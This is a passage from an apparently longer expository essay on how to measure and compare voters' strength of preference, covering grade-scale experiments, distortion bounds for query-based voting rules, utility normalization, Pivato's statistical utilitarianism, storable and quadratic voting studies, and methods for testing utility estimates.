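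Another option is to ask voters about a specific comparison. Amanatidis and colleagues study questions of the form "is this option at least d times as good as that one?" Taken literally, the answer depends on where the zero is, and a utility scale has no natural zero. If A is worth 1 and B 0.5, A is twice as good, but adding 1 to both makes A only a third better. The organiser can avoid this problem by measuring from the worst option and asking, "Is the improvement from C to B at least 40% as large as the improvement from C to A?" A voter who answers yes values B at 0.4 or more. If the organiser draws the percentage at random, the share of yes answers estimates b in the same way as the lotteries do, without a gamble. But respondents have to compare two improvements in their heads, and they make no choice that would back up their answer.

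Ge and colleagues showed that when the options share measurable features such as cost, two ordinary comparisons per voter can also reveal how preferences are distributed.

### How people use grades

Grades let voters express how strongly they feel about every option, and French experiments show how much the result depends on the scale. *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments held during the 2012 presidential election, in which 2,340 of the 4,319 people invited cast experimental ballots at their polling stations. Each participant filled in an approval ballot and a graded one. The grades ran from 0 to 2 in Saint-Étienne, from −1 to 1 in Louvigny and from 0 to 20 in Strasbourg. The researchers weighted the ballots so that participants' official votes matched the national result.

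If voters treated grades purely as distances, adding 1 to every grade in Louvigny would give the same averages as in Saint-Étienne. For several candidates it did not:

| Candidate | Average on 0, 1, 2 | Average on −1, 0, 1, plus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hollande | 0.94 | 1.14 |
| Sarkozy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Le Pen | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Joly | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| Cheminade | 0.12 | 0.51 |

Le Pen came fifth on the first scale and eighth on the second, behind three minor candidates. This is partly because a blank counted as 0, which was the lowest grade on the first scale and the middle grade on the second. But the top grade also became more common, rising from 8% to 20% of Joly's grades. On the second scale, which included a negative grade, 73% of voters gave the top grade to every candidate they approved of. On the first, which ran from 0 to 2, a majority gave at least one approved candidate only the middle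 grade. Voters seem to have used any positive number to signal support, however far it was from the other grades.

An experiment at the 2017 presidential election removed the problem of the blanks by counting each one as the lowest grade and telling voters so (Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon 2020, *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*). It also assigned the scales at random within the same polling stations. In Strasbourg, where 1,016 people took part, the negative grade still raised Cheminade's average from 0.14 to 0.37. Le Pen's rose from 0.15 to 0.18, a difference that chance could explain. Voters were apparently reluctant to give −1 to a minor candidate they did not know, but not to a well-known candidate they disliked. A researcher who read the grades as utilities would conclude that the label on the lowest grade had more than doubled Cheminade's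 value to voters.

A longer scale records finer differences only if people use the extra grades. On the scale from 0 to 20, which French schools also use, about two thirds of the grades were 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20. Rounding like this could change which option looks best. If all of A's supporters valued B at 0.15, the exact grade would be 3 out of 20, and rounding to the nearest 5 would put b at 0.25. The long scale also produced more contradictions. On 8.9% of ballots, the voter gave a candidate they approved of a lower grade than one they didn't, compared with under 4% on the two short scales. Merging the 21 grades into three bands gave much the same overall distribution as the scale from 0 to 2.

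People also differ in what they take the top grade to mean. One voter gives it to the best candidate available, while another, who thinks they are all poor, gives it to nobody. For estimating b, the organiser can remove this difference by rescaling each ballot:

Value of B = (grade of B − grade of C) / (grade of A − grade of C)

Grades of 12, 6 and 2 for A, B and C then give B 0.4, as do grades of 20, 8 and 0. Rescaling cannot undo exaggeration. A voter who would honestly give 20, 8 and 0 but writes 20, 0 and 0 adds 20 points to A's lead over B instead of 12. The 2017 experiment suggested that longer scales give more weight to voters who exaggerate, because other voters use the middle grades.

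### When there are many options

With three options, one question can be enough. A town choosing among 100 projects cannot ask every resident to value all of them. Computer scientists have therefore worked out how much a few questions per voter reduce the distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best option's welfare to the chosen option's. Amanatidis and colleagues assume that the organiser has everyone's full ranking and can ask for the exact value of any option. They do not normalise the utilities, so the answers must already be in a unit that all voters share, which in effect assumes that the calibration constants are known.

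With one question per voter and m options, the organiser asks what each person's favourite is worth and elects the option whose first-choice voters give the highest total, T. The best option is worth at most T to the voters who rank it first. The other voters value it no more than their favourites, which are worth at most (m − 1) × T to them in total. The best option is therefore worth at most m × T and the winner at least T, so the distortion is at most m. Without normalisation, no rule that asks each voter for one value can guarantee distortion of a lower order than m. If a convention sets everyone's favourite at 1, the question is useless because the rule reduces to plurality. The organiser should then ask about lower choices, as the question about B does.

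About log m questions per voter bring the distortion down to order √m. For 100 options, the rule works like this:

1. Ask the voter what their favourite is worth.
2. Find the last option in the voter's ranking that is worth at least a tenth of that. Ask about the option in the middle of the ranking, then about the middle of whichever half contains the cutoff, and so on. About seven questions are enough.
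3. Credit the favourite with its full value, the other options down to the cutoff with a tenth of it, and the rest with nothing.
4. Elect the option with the most credit.

The distortion is at most 20, the sum of two errors of at most 10 each. Credit understates the value of options above the cutoff by a factor of at most 10. Options below the cutoff get no credit, but each is worth less than a tenth as much as the voter's favourite, and the voters' favourites together are worth at most 100 times as much as the winner, so ignoring these options adds at most 10 to the distortion.

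Using several cutoffs reduces both errors. With 100 options, seven cutoffs take about 50 questions per voter and bring the distortion below 4. In general, about log² m questions per voter keep the distortion below a constant for any number of options m. This is only modestly fewer questions with 100 options, since 100 questions would reveal all of a voter's utilities, but far fewer with 10,000. Amanatidis and colleagues also show that the answers can be wrong by a constant factor, such as 2, without changing these growth rates. This covers rounded grades, but not voters who report a large value for an option they value at almost zero.

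Ebadian and Shah (2025), in *Every Bit Helps*, found a much better use for the first few questions. Their rule also begins by asking each voter what their favourite option is worth. It then picks a shortlist, of about ten options if there are 100 and each voter answers two questions. It chooses the shortlist so that, for any option left off, the voters who prefer that option to everything on the shortlist account for only a small share of the value reported so far. Each voter then says what their favourite on the shortlist is worth. With more questions, the shortlists shrink more gradually, for example from 100 options to about 22 and then 5. Finally, for each voter, the rule credits each option with the highest value that voter has given to it or to anything they rank below it.

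| Questions per voter | Distortion grows in proportion to | Result from |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | |
| 1 | m | Amanatidis and colleagues |
| 2 | √m | Ebadian and Shah |
| 3 | Cube root of m | Ebadian and Shah |
| About log m | log m | Ebadian and Shah |
| About log² m | Constant | Amanatidis and colleagues |

For a fixed number of questions, no rule can achieve a lower order of distortion than the table shows. If there are fewer voters than options, the number of voters replaces m, so a board of nine choosing among 1,000 sites faces a distortion of order 3 with two questions each. These are growth rates, and the constants may be large. A shortlist that meets the condition exactly may not exist, so the proof allows the dissatisfied group to be up to about 32 times as large as the ideal. The questions must also be asked in rounds, because the second depends on everybody's answers to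 the first. This is feasible with software but difficult in a postal survey.

The number of questions needed for constant distortion is still unclear. Caragiannis and Fehrs prove that at least about log m are necessary, and log² m are known to be enough.

### One question for a random electorate

These guarantees cover the worst possible electorate. Caragiannis and Fehrs also study electorates in which each voter's value for each option is random, where rules that use only rankings can do badly even on average. Their best results are for yes-or-no values, where an option is worth 1 to a voter with probability p and 0 otherwise.

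The organiser can then learn a lot by asking each voter one question. If there are 20 projects and each voter finds a quarter of them useful on average, the question is whether the fifth project in the voter's ranking is useful. A voter who says yes must also find the four above it useful, so all five get a point, and the project with the most points wins. On average, the best project's welfare is at most 27 times the winner's, however many voters and projects there are. With 20 projects, picking one at random gives a better guarantee, a ratio of at most 20, but the ratio for a random pick grows with the number of projects.

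The improvement is clearest when preferences are rare. If voters find fewer than one project useful on average, the organiser asks about each voter's favourite, and the ratio is at most 2.6. In the case described earlier, where typically only one person in the electorate cares about anything, the answers identify that person and the ratio is below 2. When values are not simply yes or no, a variant that draws a cutoff at random still asks each voter only one question, and its ratio grows only like log m for many distributions.

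The result assumes that voters' values are independent and that the organiser knows p, which is needed to choose the right question. Without these assumptions, no deterministic rule that asks one question can do better than order √m, even with yes-or-no values.

### Cutoffs for electing committees

An organiser can avoid the rounds that shortlists require by asking all voters to sort the options by the same utility cutoffs. In *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting*, Latifian, Nilipour and Voudouris work out how many cutoffs the organiser needs when voters elect a committee of fixed size and each voter's utilities sum to 1. For each voter, the rule credits a candidate with the lower end of the range where the voter put them. It then elects the committee with the highest total.

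With m candidates and t cutoffs, each the same fraction of the one before, the distortion is at most 2 × (2m)^(1/t). For 50 candidates, this bound is 200 with one cutoff, 20 with two (at 0.1 and 0.01) and below 4 with seven. The guarantee holds for committees of any size, whether voters care about the total value of the members or only about their favourite among them.

The low cutoffs are essential because, if the only cutoff is 0.5, every voter may value all 50 candidates below it and mark nobody, and the distortion then has no limit. Choosing a committee at random half the time protects against this, and lowers the guarantee with one cutoff from 200 to about 14. But with a cutoff of 0.01, a voter has to judge whether a candidate accounts for at least a hundredth of the total value of all 50, which few people could do. An organiser could instead set the cutoffs relative to each voter's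 best and worst candidates, as the lottery question does, but the guarantee would no longer apply as it stands.

Fewer questions may be enough when voters and candidates all have positions on a single scale. *On the Distortion of Committee Election with 1-Euclidean Preferences* (Fotakis, Gourvès and Patsilinakos, 2025) measures distortion by the distance between voters and the committee. For n voters and a committee of k members, the distortion has no limit with k − 3 or fewer questions about these distances, while about k × log n questions keep it below a constant.

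## Comparing voters and choosing an option

Lottery questions, grades and models of past votes all give each voter's utilities on that voter's own scale. To add them up, an organiser has to choose the calibration constants. The usual method, which economists call relative utilitarianism, gives every voter a constant of 1 on the 0–1 scale. According to *Fair Utilitarianism*, Arrow credited this way of scaling utilities to Abraham Kaplan.

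### Equal say and equal stakes

*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, by Aziz, lists the reasons researchers give for normalizing voters' utilities. The main one is fairness, since normalization gives everyone an equal say, much as one vote each does. It also stops people from gaining influence by multiplying all their reported utilities by a thousand. Aziz adds that without some form of normalization, researchers have little hope of proving useful limits on distortion.

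Giving voters an equal say is a judgement about how much influence they should have, and it doesn't measure how much they have at stake. The 0–1 scale also treats near-indifference oddly, because a voter with the faintest preference counts as much as one with a strong preference, while an indifferent voter adds nothing to the comparison.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that this rule is the only way to compare people's preferences and that it is unfair. He concluded that well-being cannot consist in getting what one prefers. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that Hausman does not show that the rule is the only way.

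In case two, the 55 voters value B at 0.1. Raising the stakes of the other 45 by 20% lifts B's total from 50.5 to 59.5, above A's 55. B overtakes A once the increase exceeds 10%, so an organiser would need to know the two groups' relative stakes quite precisely.

### Which options set the range

The 0–1 scale also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose that someone nominates a fourth option, D. The 55 place it as far below C as C is below A, and the 45 think it exactly as bad as A. In case two, different conventions then give these totals:

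| Convention | Welfare of A | Welfare of B | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range over A, B and C | 55 | 50.5 | A |
| Range over A and B only | 55 | 45 | A |
| Range over A, B, C and D | 55 | 75.3 | B |
| Each voter's utilities for A, B and C sum to 1 | 50 | 28.7 | A |

Nobody wants D, but nominating it makes B the winner, because the 55 voters now put B at 0.55 instead of 0.1. Removing an option can also change the winner. In case one, B beats A by 94.5 to 55 with C on the list but loses by 45 to 55 without it. With only two options, equal ranges always give the same result as majority rule.

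*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) derives two versions of the scale from axioms. In both, a planner ranks lotteries consistently, respects unanimous preferences and ignores who holds which preference. If the planner may use only preferences over the available options, the only rule that satisfies the axioms adds up utilities scaled over those options. If the planner may also consider options that are merely possible, but cannot let availability affect the ranking, the only such rule adds up utilities scaled over every possible option. The proofs require at least 2n + 4 possible options for n voters.

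One argument for looking beyond the two options uses an example of five children. Four of them get 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y, and the fifth has a fatal illness that only y would cure. If each child's utilities are scaled over x and y alone, x wins by 4 to 1. If the range also includes the death of each of the other four children, one toy is worth almost nothing on their scales, and y wins by nearly 5 to 4.

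The wider range gives a much better answer here, but somebody has to decide which outcomes count as possible. For a public vote, the organiser could at least settle the list before collecting any utilities, so that nobody can add a decoy after seeing the estimates.

Another approach is to compare utilities using something outside the options that affects everyone's utility equally. Pounds can serve as the common unit if an extra pound always raises each voter's utility by the same amount, however much they already have. Suppose that in case two each of the 55 would pay £50 to have A instead of C, and each of the 45 would pay £60 to have B instead of A. A is then worth £2,750 in total and B £2,975. But a rich voter may offer more only because an extra pound adds less to their utility.

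In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) extend this idea from money to any change that could serve as a unit. They show that several units can fit the same preferences and rank the options differently, so preferences alone cannot show which unit is right. One choice of unit gives relative utilitarianism, and another gives the rule that multiplies voters' utilities instead of adding them. If each voter's worst option counts as 0, multiplying selects B in both cases, because A is worth 0 to the 45 voters and C is worth 0 to the 55.

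### When unknown stakes average out

An organiser may not need to know each voter's constant. Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, shows that errors in the constants tend to cancel in a large electorate, as do errors in the utilities, provided that they are independent from one voter to the next. The argument runs as follows:

1. Let U(a) be the true welfare of option a per voter, which is the average of c_i u_i(a).
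2. The organiser knows neither c_i nor u_i(a), but has an estimate v_i(a) = u_i(a) + ε_i(a), where ε_i(a) is an error. Let V(a) be the average of these estimates, with every constant treated as 1.
3. The difference U(a) − V(a) is the average of (c_i − 1)u_i(a) − ε_i(a). If the constants average 1 and the errors average 0, its expected value is 0.
4. Because the constants and errors are independent, the variance of this difference is at most (M²σ_c² + σ_ε²)/n, which shrinks as the number of voters grows.
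5. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a quantity strays far from its average. It implies that V(a) misses U(a) by more than δ/2 with a probability of at most 4(M²σ_c² + σ_ε²)/(nδ²).
6. If V is within δ/2 of U both for the best option and for the option with the highest V, choosing the latter loses at most δ.

Allowing a probability of p/2 for a miss on each of the two options gives the sufficient number of voters:

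n = 8(M²σ_c² + σ_ε²)/(pδ²)

The symbols mean:

- n is the number of voters.
- M² is a limit on the average squared utility of any option. On the 0–1 scale, M is 1.
- σ_c² is the largest variance of any voter's calibration constant.
- σ_ε² is the largest variance of the error in any estimated utility.
- δ is the loss of welfare per voter that the organiser will tolerate.
- p is the probability of a larger loss that the organiser will accept.

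In Pivato's example, utilities lie between −9 and 9 and M is 5. The constants have a variance of 1 and the errors a variance of 5. The organiser wants to be 99% sure of losing no more than 0.2, or about 1.1% of the scale. The formula gives 8 × (25 + 5)/(0.01 × 0.04) = 600,000 voters.

The proof treats the best option and the chosen option as fixed in advance, but both depend partly on chance. With m options, requiring all m averages to be accurate is safer, and it replaces the 8 with 4m. This changes nothing for two options, but with three the example needs 900,000 voters.

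Both figures are very conservative, because Chebyshev's inequality has to hold for any distribution. Suppose an electorate splits 55% to 45% with the preferences of case two, and the constants average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. With a tolerance equal to A's lead of 0.045 per voter, the formula gives about 99,000 voters. Averages over many voters follow a bell curve, and a direct calculation using this shows that about 600 voters are enough to be 99% sure that A is best.

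### When one side cares more

The result depends on the constants having the same average on both sides. Pivato notes that we can assume an average of 1 without loss of generality, because a voter whose constant averages 1.2 could instead have utilities 1.2 times as large. But an organiser who has already scaled everyone's utilities from 0 to 1 can't make this adjustment, so the assumption could be false.

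Suppose that the 45% care 20% more on average, so that B is really better by 0.045 per voter. The organiser still calculates 0.55 for A and 0.505 for B, and chooses A. With the same spread of constants as before, the chance that this choice is wrong is:

| Number of voters | Both sides care equally on average | The 45% care 20% more on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
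| 10,000 | Almost 0 | Almost 100% |

Adding voters averages out the random error but not the bias, so a larger electorate makes a mistake caused by the bias more certain. The same applies to errors shared across many voters' estimated utilities.

### Scores for each rank

The same theorem supports the rule of Boutilier and colleagues that scores each place on a ballot by the average utility of an option ranked there. Pivato allows any rankings, but assumes that the utilities behind every ranking are drawn at random from one distribution. A voter's actual utilities then differ from the average for each place by random errors, which cancel out in a large electorate, so the winner is almost certainly the best option or very close to it.

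With three options, the scores are the same as Borda's for any symmetric distribution. With more options the distribution matters. For seven options and normally distributed values, Pivato gives these scores, rescaled to run from 1 to −1:

| Place on the ballot | Normally distributed utilities | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 3rd | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| 4th | 0 | 0 |
| 5th | −0.26 | −0.33 |
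| 6th | −0.56 | −0.67 |
| 7th | −1 | −1 |

Normally distributed values cluster around the middle, so moving up one place matters most at the top and bottom of the ballot. Suppose there are four options, and everyone ranks X second, while 60% rank Y first and 40% rank it fourth. Borda elects X by 0.67 to 0.60, but the normal scores elect Y by 0.60 to 0.56.

The model assumes that the 55 value B at 0.5 on average, so B wins on scores, which is the wrong result in case two. If the organiser has asked the lottery question, they can use the measured average instead. The model also assumes that voters with different rankings have equally strong preferences on average.

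In a polarised electorate, people may like some options and reject the rest, with little in between. Pivato shows that approval voting then chooses an option close to the best, however many options each voter likes. This holds if voters approve exactly the options they like, and if everyone's values for liked options come from one distribution and their values for disliked options from another.

### When the majority winner is best

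A majority prefers A to B if the median of voters' utility gaps, u_i(A) − u_i(B), is positive. Once all utilities are on a common scale, A has higher welfare than B if the average gap is positive. Pivato calls a set of utilities reasonable if the median and average gaps have the same sign for every pair of options. The option with the highest welfare then beats every other option by a majority.

In case two, the median gap between A and B is 0.9 and the average is 0.045, so A is ahead on both. In case one, the median is 0.1 and the average is −0.395, so a majority prefers A but B is better on average. The median and the average always lie within one standard deviation of each other, so they can have opposite signs only when the average gap is within one standard deviation of zero.

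Many standard models produce reasonable utilities in large electorates. In one, utilities follow a bell curve and no two options have the same average. In another, voters are spread symmetrically around a central position and utility falls by the squared distance. In Pivato's example with seven options and 10,000 voters, the probability that utilities are reasonable is at least 97.5%, even if the variance of some gap is ten times the square of its average. Pivato (2014) adds in *Condorcet Meets Bentham* that several voting games with strategic voters lead to the same option.

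Like the sign estimator, these models assume a symmetry that rules out a majority with weak preferences facing a minority with strong ones. The rankings alone would not show whether this was the case.

### Making strong preferences costly

An organiser can find out whether one side cares more by making voters give something up to claim a strong preference. Voting already does this to some extent because it takes effort. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* (Krishna and Morgan, 2012) proves that voluntary voting can lead large elections to the best option, and that simple majority rule is the only threshold with this property. But voting takes some people much more effort than others. Other methods give everyone the same number of votes to spread over several decisions.

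With storable votes, each person has one ordinary vote on every proposal and a bonus vote to add to any one of them. Voters who use the bonus on the proposal they care about most are more likely to win there, and a little less likely to win elsewhere. Suppose that there are four proposals, and each voter's strength of preference on each is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The average strength is 0.5, but the average for the voter's top proposal is 0.8. If neither side of a proposal cares more on average, the improvement over deciding by coin toss, compared with the improvement under majority rule, is

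(4 × 0.5 + 0.8)/(0.5 × 5) = 1.12

The bonus vote therefore adds about 12% to the benefit of voting. *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, by Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, found that people in laboratory tests followed simpler strategies than the theory recommends, but their gains were close to its predictions.

With quadratic voting, x votes on a proposal cost x² credits, so one vote costs 1, two cost 4 and three cost 9. Posner and Weyl recommend it in *Voting Squared* (2015) to protect minorities with strong preferences from indifferent majorities. If each vote cost one credit, a voter who thought every vote equally likely to matter would spend everything on their top issue. Under quadratic voting, each extra vote on a proposal costs more than the last, so the same voter does best to cast votes in proportion to the strength of their preferences. For example, a voter with 100 credits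 who values winning one proposal at 3 and another at 4 should cast 6 votes on the first and 8 on the second, which costs 36 + 64 credits.

A voter who values the same proposals at 30 and 40 also casts 6 and 8 votes. With a fixed budget, votes measure how strongly a person feels about one issue compared with another, but not how much they care overall compared with other people. In the original version of quadratic voting, people paid for votes with money, which avoids this limit but gives the rich more influence.

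### Four California propositions

In *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, Casella and Sanchez (2017) tested both systems in May 2016 on four initiatives that campaigners were preparing for the California ballot. The initiatives concerned bilingual education, reporting undocumented immigrants, teachers' tenure and public votes on large infrastructure projects. They recruited 647 Californians online, who each voted on the initiatives and then divided 100 points among them according to importance.

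Casella and Sanchez then randomly assigned the respondents to one of the two systems. After unusable answers were dropped, 306 people had a bonus vote and 313 used a simplified form of quadratic voting. The second group could cast four votes of weight 1, three of weight 1.2, two of weight 1.5 or one of weight 2, with no more than one per proposal. These are roughly the weights that a budget of four credits would allow. To give the votes some consequence, they promised $250 to an organisation supporting any proposal that passed.

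All four results were the same as under majority rule. To see what might happen in similar electorates, the researchers drew 10,000 random samples from each group's answers, allowing the same person to appear more than once. They measured welfare by adding up the points of the people on the winning side. On their scale, coin tosses score 0% and always choosing the side with more points scores 100%:

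| | Storable votes group | Quadratic voting group |
|---|---|---|
| Samples in which a minority won at least one proposal | 35% | 30% |
| Score under majority rule | 71% | 94% |
| Score under the new system | 85% | 98% |

These figures average over four assumptions about how people use their votes. When the simulation used the respondents' actual choices, storable votes gained 29% of what majority rule had missed, and quadratic voting gained 64%. The differences in score were not statistically significant. With those choices, welfare fell in 28% of the samples in which a minority won under storable votes, and in 36% of those in which a minority won under quadratic voting.

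The immigration proposal came closest to being a case of an intense minority. In the storable votes group it lost by 129 to 125, although its supporters had assigned more points in total than its opponents. Bonus votes widened the margin against it to 181 to 170. In the other group the opponents had both more votes and more points. With margins this small, chance may explain the difference between the groups.

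Casella and Sanchez measured welfare by the points respondents assigned from a fixed budget, so someone with a great deal at stake in all four proposals counted the same as someone who hardly cared about any of them. The experiment shows that people can express which issues matter most to them and that this can improve decisions across several issues, but it cannot show whether the winning side had more at stake in absolute terms.

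### Comparing votes with behaviour

Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, compared survey answers with what people did afterwards. In October 2018 they asked 3,551 Americans, from a panel designed to represent the adult population, for their views on ten policies. They randomly assigned each person to one of three methods. In the first, people said whether they favoured or opposed each policy, and whether a great deal, moderately or a little. In the second, they also said how important the issue was to them personally. In the third, they had 100 credits to spend on quadratic votes.

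Respondents then decided how much of a possible $100 lottery prize they would give to a group campaigning for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later, 1,569 of them could write to their senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage. They could also reward or punish another participant who held particular views on guns and immigration.

Under the first method, most supporters of gun control chose the strongest answer, whether or not they later donated. Quadratic votes better separated those who donated from those who didn't. The predicted change in donations to groups campaigning on guns, from the lowest to the highest answer, was 0.59 standard deviations larger with quadratic votes than with the first method. On the four later measures, the link between answers and behaviour was at least twice as strong with quadratic votes. Adding the importance question strengthened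 the link by at most 50%, and none of the improvements was statistically significant.

Part of this advantage may come from the scale itself, since few people cast seven votes on one issue, and those who do are a smaller and more committed group than those who answer "a great deal". Cavaillé and colleagues also acknowledge that the noise in the answers rose along with the signal.

Their data also bear on the assumption that stakes are independent of preferences. Nearly everyone strongly supported equal pay under the first method, but with quadratic votes, the share of women among supporters rose steadily with the number of votes cast. People who had young children or planned to have children also cast more votes for parental leave. Personal circumstances affect how much people care and often which side they take, so the bias is probably common.

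### Budgets and attention

One objection to these methods is that the answers depend on the budget and on the other issues in the survey. The voter with 100 credits casts 6 and 8 votes on two proposals worth 3 and 4. If the survey adds a third proposal worth 12, the best use of the same credits is about 2.3, 3.1 and 9.2 votes. Support for the first proposal seems to have fallen by more than half, although the voter's opinion of it hasn't changed.

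Cavaillé and colleagues accept that this makes different surveys hard to compare. They reply that real politics also forces people to give up one goal for another, so a researcher should choose a list that reflects the actual trade-offs. They also acknowledge that a tight budget may lead people to cut votes arbitrarily. The Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022), which also checked survey answers against donations, found that answers given with medium and large budgets matched the donations better than answers given with small ones.

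Another objection is that the answers measure patience and attention. Quadratic voting requires a 90-second training video, and 6% of the people assigned to it dropped out, compared with 1% for the other methods. In the California experiment, 40% of the quadratic voting group put everything into a single vote, though in theory only 24% should have. Cavaillé and colleagues found no sign that party or ideology predicted who dropped out, and they argue that having to choose helps people work out what they care about. Quarfoot and colleagues report in *Quadratic voting in the wild* that the method gave a clearer picture of the most strongly motivated respondents than conventional questions did.

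A simpler design may work about as well as quadratic prices. In a preliminary result from the Crowd Dynamics Lab, a fixed budget with a constant price per vote did not do significantly worse, so the benefit may come mainly from having a limited budget. Better measurement doesn't necessarily change decisions. In *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*, Bassetti, Chen and Dias sent summaries of residents' opinions to city councillors in Brisbane. The councillors' votes followed residents' preferences about equally closely whether the summaries came from quadratic or conventional surveys, but the pilot was too small to detect a modest difference.

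The hardest objection is that two respondents who each spend 9 credits on a proposal may not care about it equally. Cavaillé and colleagues reply that other survey questions have the same problem, since people also differ in what they mean by "extremely important". That is a fair defence of quadratic voting against other surveys, but the calibration constants are still unknown.

### Choosing when the stakes are uncertain

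An organiser can still calculate how large a difference in stakes would change the decision. Let r be the stakes of the 45 relative to those of the 55. B has the higher welfare than A when

r > 55(1 − b)/45

where b is the average value that the 55 put on B.

| Value of b | B is better than A if r is above |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 |

If the lottery question gives an estimate of 0.4 for b, B is the better choice unless the 55 have at least 36% more at stake than the 45. If b could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, that threshold could be anywhere from 17% to 64%. If the threshold is near 17%, even modest evidence that the 55 have more at stake should make the organiser reconsider choosing B.

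When r is uncertain, only its average matters for expected welfare, because B's total rises linearly with r. Suppose that in case two the organiser thinks the 45 are equally likely to have the same stakes as the 55 or stakes 40% higher. The average of r is then 1.2, so B has the higher expected welfare, 59.5 against 55.

A quadratic survey can give a rough estimate of r if the choice between A and B is one item on a longer list. People cast votes on that item in proportion to their gaps between A and B, which average 1 − b for the 55 and r for the 45. If each of the 45 casts 1.2 times as many votes on it as each of the 55, r is about 1.2 × (1 − b). In case two that is 1.08, slightly too low for B to beat A. The estimate assumes that the two groups care equally about the list as a whole. An organiser can make this more plausible by including matters important to both groups, and should publish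 the list with the result so that others can judge the assumption.

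## Testing an estimate against other evidence

Nobody can observe a voter's true utilities, so researchers usually test an estimate by checking whether it predicts votes that were not used to produce it. For example, an ideal-point model that has estimated a councillor's position from forty votes should be able to predict the next ten.

### Predicting hidden votes

Researchers call this held-out testing:

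1. Hide some of the votes before fitting anything.
2. Fit the model to the rest.
3. Predict the hidden votes, and work out what share of the predictions are right.
4. Work out what share a few simple rules would have got right on the same votes.

The votes a researcher should hide depend on the purpose of the estimate. To test predictions of members' views on new proposals, the researcher should hide every vote on some proposals, because a model can use any visible votes on a proposal to predict the hidden ones. To test predictions for people who have never voted, the researcher should hide every vote by some people.

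The simple rules matter because a high score may be easy to get. If members vote yes 90% of the time, a rule that always predicts yes is right 90% of the time, and a model that scores 91% is barely better. For politicians, the obvious rule is to predict that they will vote with their party. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tests predictions of votes in the European Parliament. A rule that predicted each member would vote as their political group usually had was right 65% of the time, and the language model Mistral-Large was right 75% of the time. A rule that used the group's majority on the same vote did better still, but that majority is not known until after the vote.

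People's own inconsistency limits how accurately a model can predict their answers. Suppose voters are all equally consistent and give the same answer 90% of the time when asked a question twice. Each then gives their usual answer about 95% of the time, so no model can predict more than about 95% of answers correctly. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) uses repeated answers this way to judge "digital twins", language models set up to answer as a particular person would. Participants did the same 17 tasks twice, so the researchers could compare each twin's accuracy with the person's own consistency.

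### What accuracy cannot confirm

In the running example, the 55 voters value B at 0.9 in case one and at 0.1 in case two. Both sets of utilities correctly predict all 100 rankings and every sincere vote between any two of the options. However many of these votes a researcher holds out for testing, both sets will score 100%, although they imply different best options.

Noisy votes help a little if the researcher scores the predicted probabilities, not just the predicted winner. With β = 5, each of the 55 chooses A over B 62% of the time in case one and 99% of the time in case two. Both models predict A, but if the true figure is 62%, the 55 will choose B 38% of the time, far more often than the 1% the second model predicts. The researcher still has to tell noise from disagreement.

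### Tests of strength

A better test is to hide some answers to strength questions. Take the lottery question, which offers B for certain or a random chance t of A. If a voter's true value for B is u and the estimate is v, the prediction is wrong only when t falls between the two. The share of correct predictions is therefore 1 − |u − v|:

| Estimated value of B | Correct if the true value is 0.9 | Correct if the true value is 0.1 |
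|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (case one) | 100% | 20% |
| 0.5 for everyone | 60% | 60% |
| 0.1 (case two) | 20% | 100% |

An estimate that scores 85% against careful answers is off by 0.15 per voter on average. The organiser should compare that score with the score from giving every voter the same value, because individual estimates are worth having only if they do better.

Held-out answers of the same kind have the same faults as the answers used in fitting. If respondents are cautious about gambles, the estimate will overstate b and the test will not reveal the error. It is safer to test lottery answers against a different kind of evidence. Cavaillé and colleagues made this kind of check when they compared survey answers with donations.

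Votes on a different agenda can also test strength of preference if they make people trade one gap against another. Suppose that the group chooses an option each year, and the organiser has them vote on whether to have B in both years or A this year and C next year. If utilities add up over the two years, the 55 value the first plan at 2b and the second at 1, so they would vote for B twice in case one and for A followed by C in case two. The other 45 prefer B twice in both cases, so B twice would win 100 to 0 in case one and lose 55 to 45 in case two. The vote has real consequences and involves no gambling. The test fails if people value variety or expect circumstances to change by next year.

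None of these tests can check the calibration constants, which don't affect any voter's answers.

### Platforms and parties in Japan

When an estimate fails to predict votes, the estimate may be wrong, or the votes may depend on something it was not meant to measure. Kuriwaki, Horiuchi and Smith (2025) had to distinguish these possibilities in *Winning Elections with Unpopular Policies*, a study of Japan's Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which has governed for most of the time since 1955.

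The researchers surveyed 6,065 eligible voters during the 2017 general election campaign, 3,675 in 2021 and 4,095 in 2024. Respondents chose between pairs of invented manifestos, 20 pairs in 2017 and six in each later survey. Each manifesto combined real party positions on five issues (seven in 2024), drawn at random and shown without party names. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much people of a given region, age, education, income, employment status, gender and ideology liked each combination. They then applied these estimates to each party's actual positions to calculate every respondent's utility for its platform.

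Of the 10,720 respondents who intended to vote for one of the main parties, 38% intended to vote for the LDP, but only 687 (6%) liked its platform best. The published percentages imply that about seven in ten of these LDP voters liked an opposition party's platform best. The Japan Innovation Party's platform was the most popular, but 44% of the people who liked it best intended to vote for the LDP and only 16% for the Japan Innovation Party.

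The researchers also tested how well the platform utilities predicted votes in the 2021 survey. A model that used only these utilities predicted 22% of the votes correctly, compared with 17% for a random guess among six parties. A model that ignored policy and gave each party a fixed advantage got 43% right by predicting that everyone would vote for the LDP.

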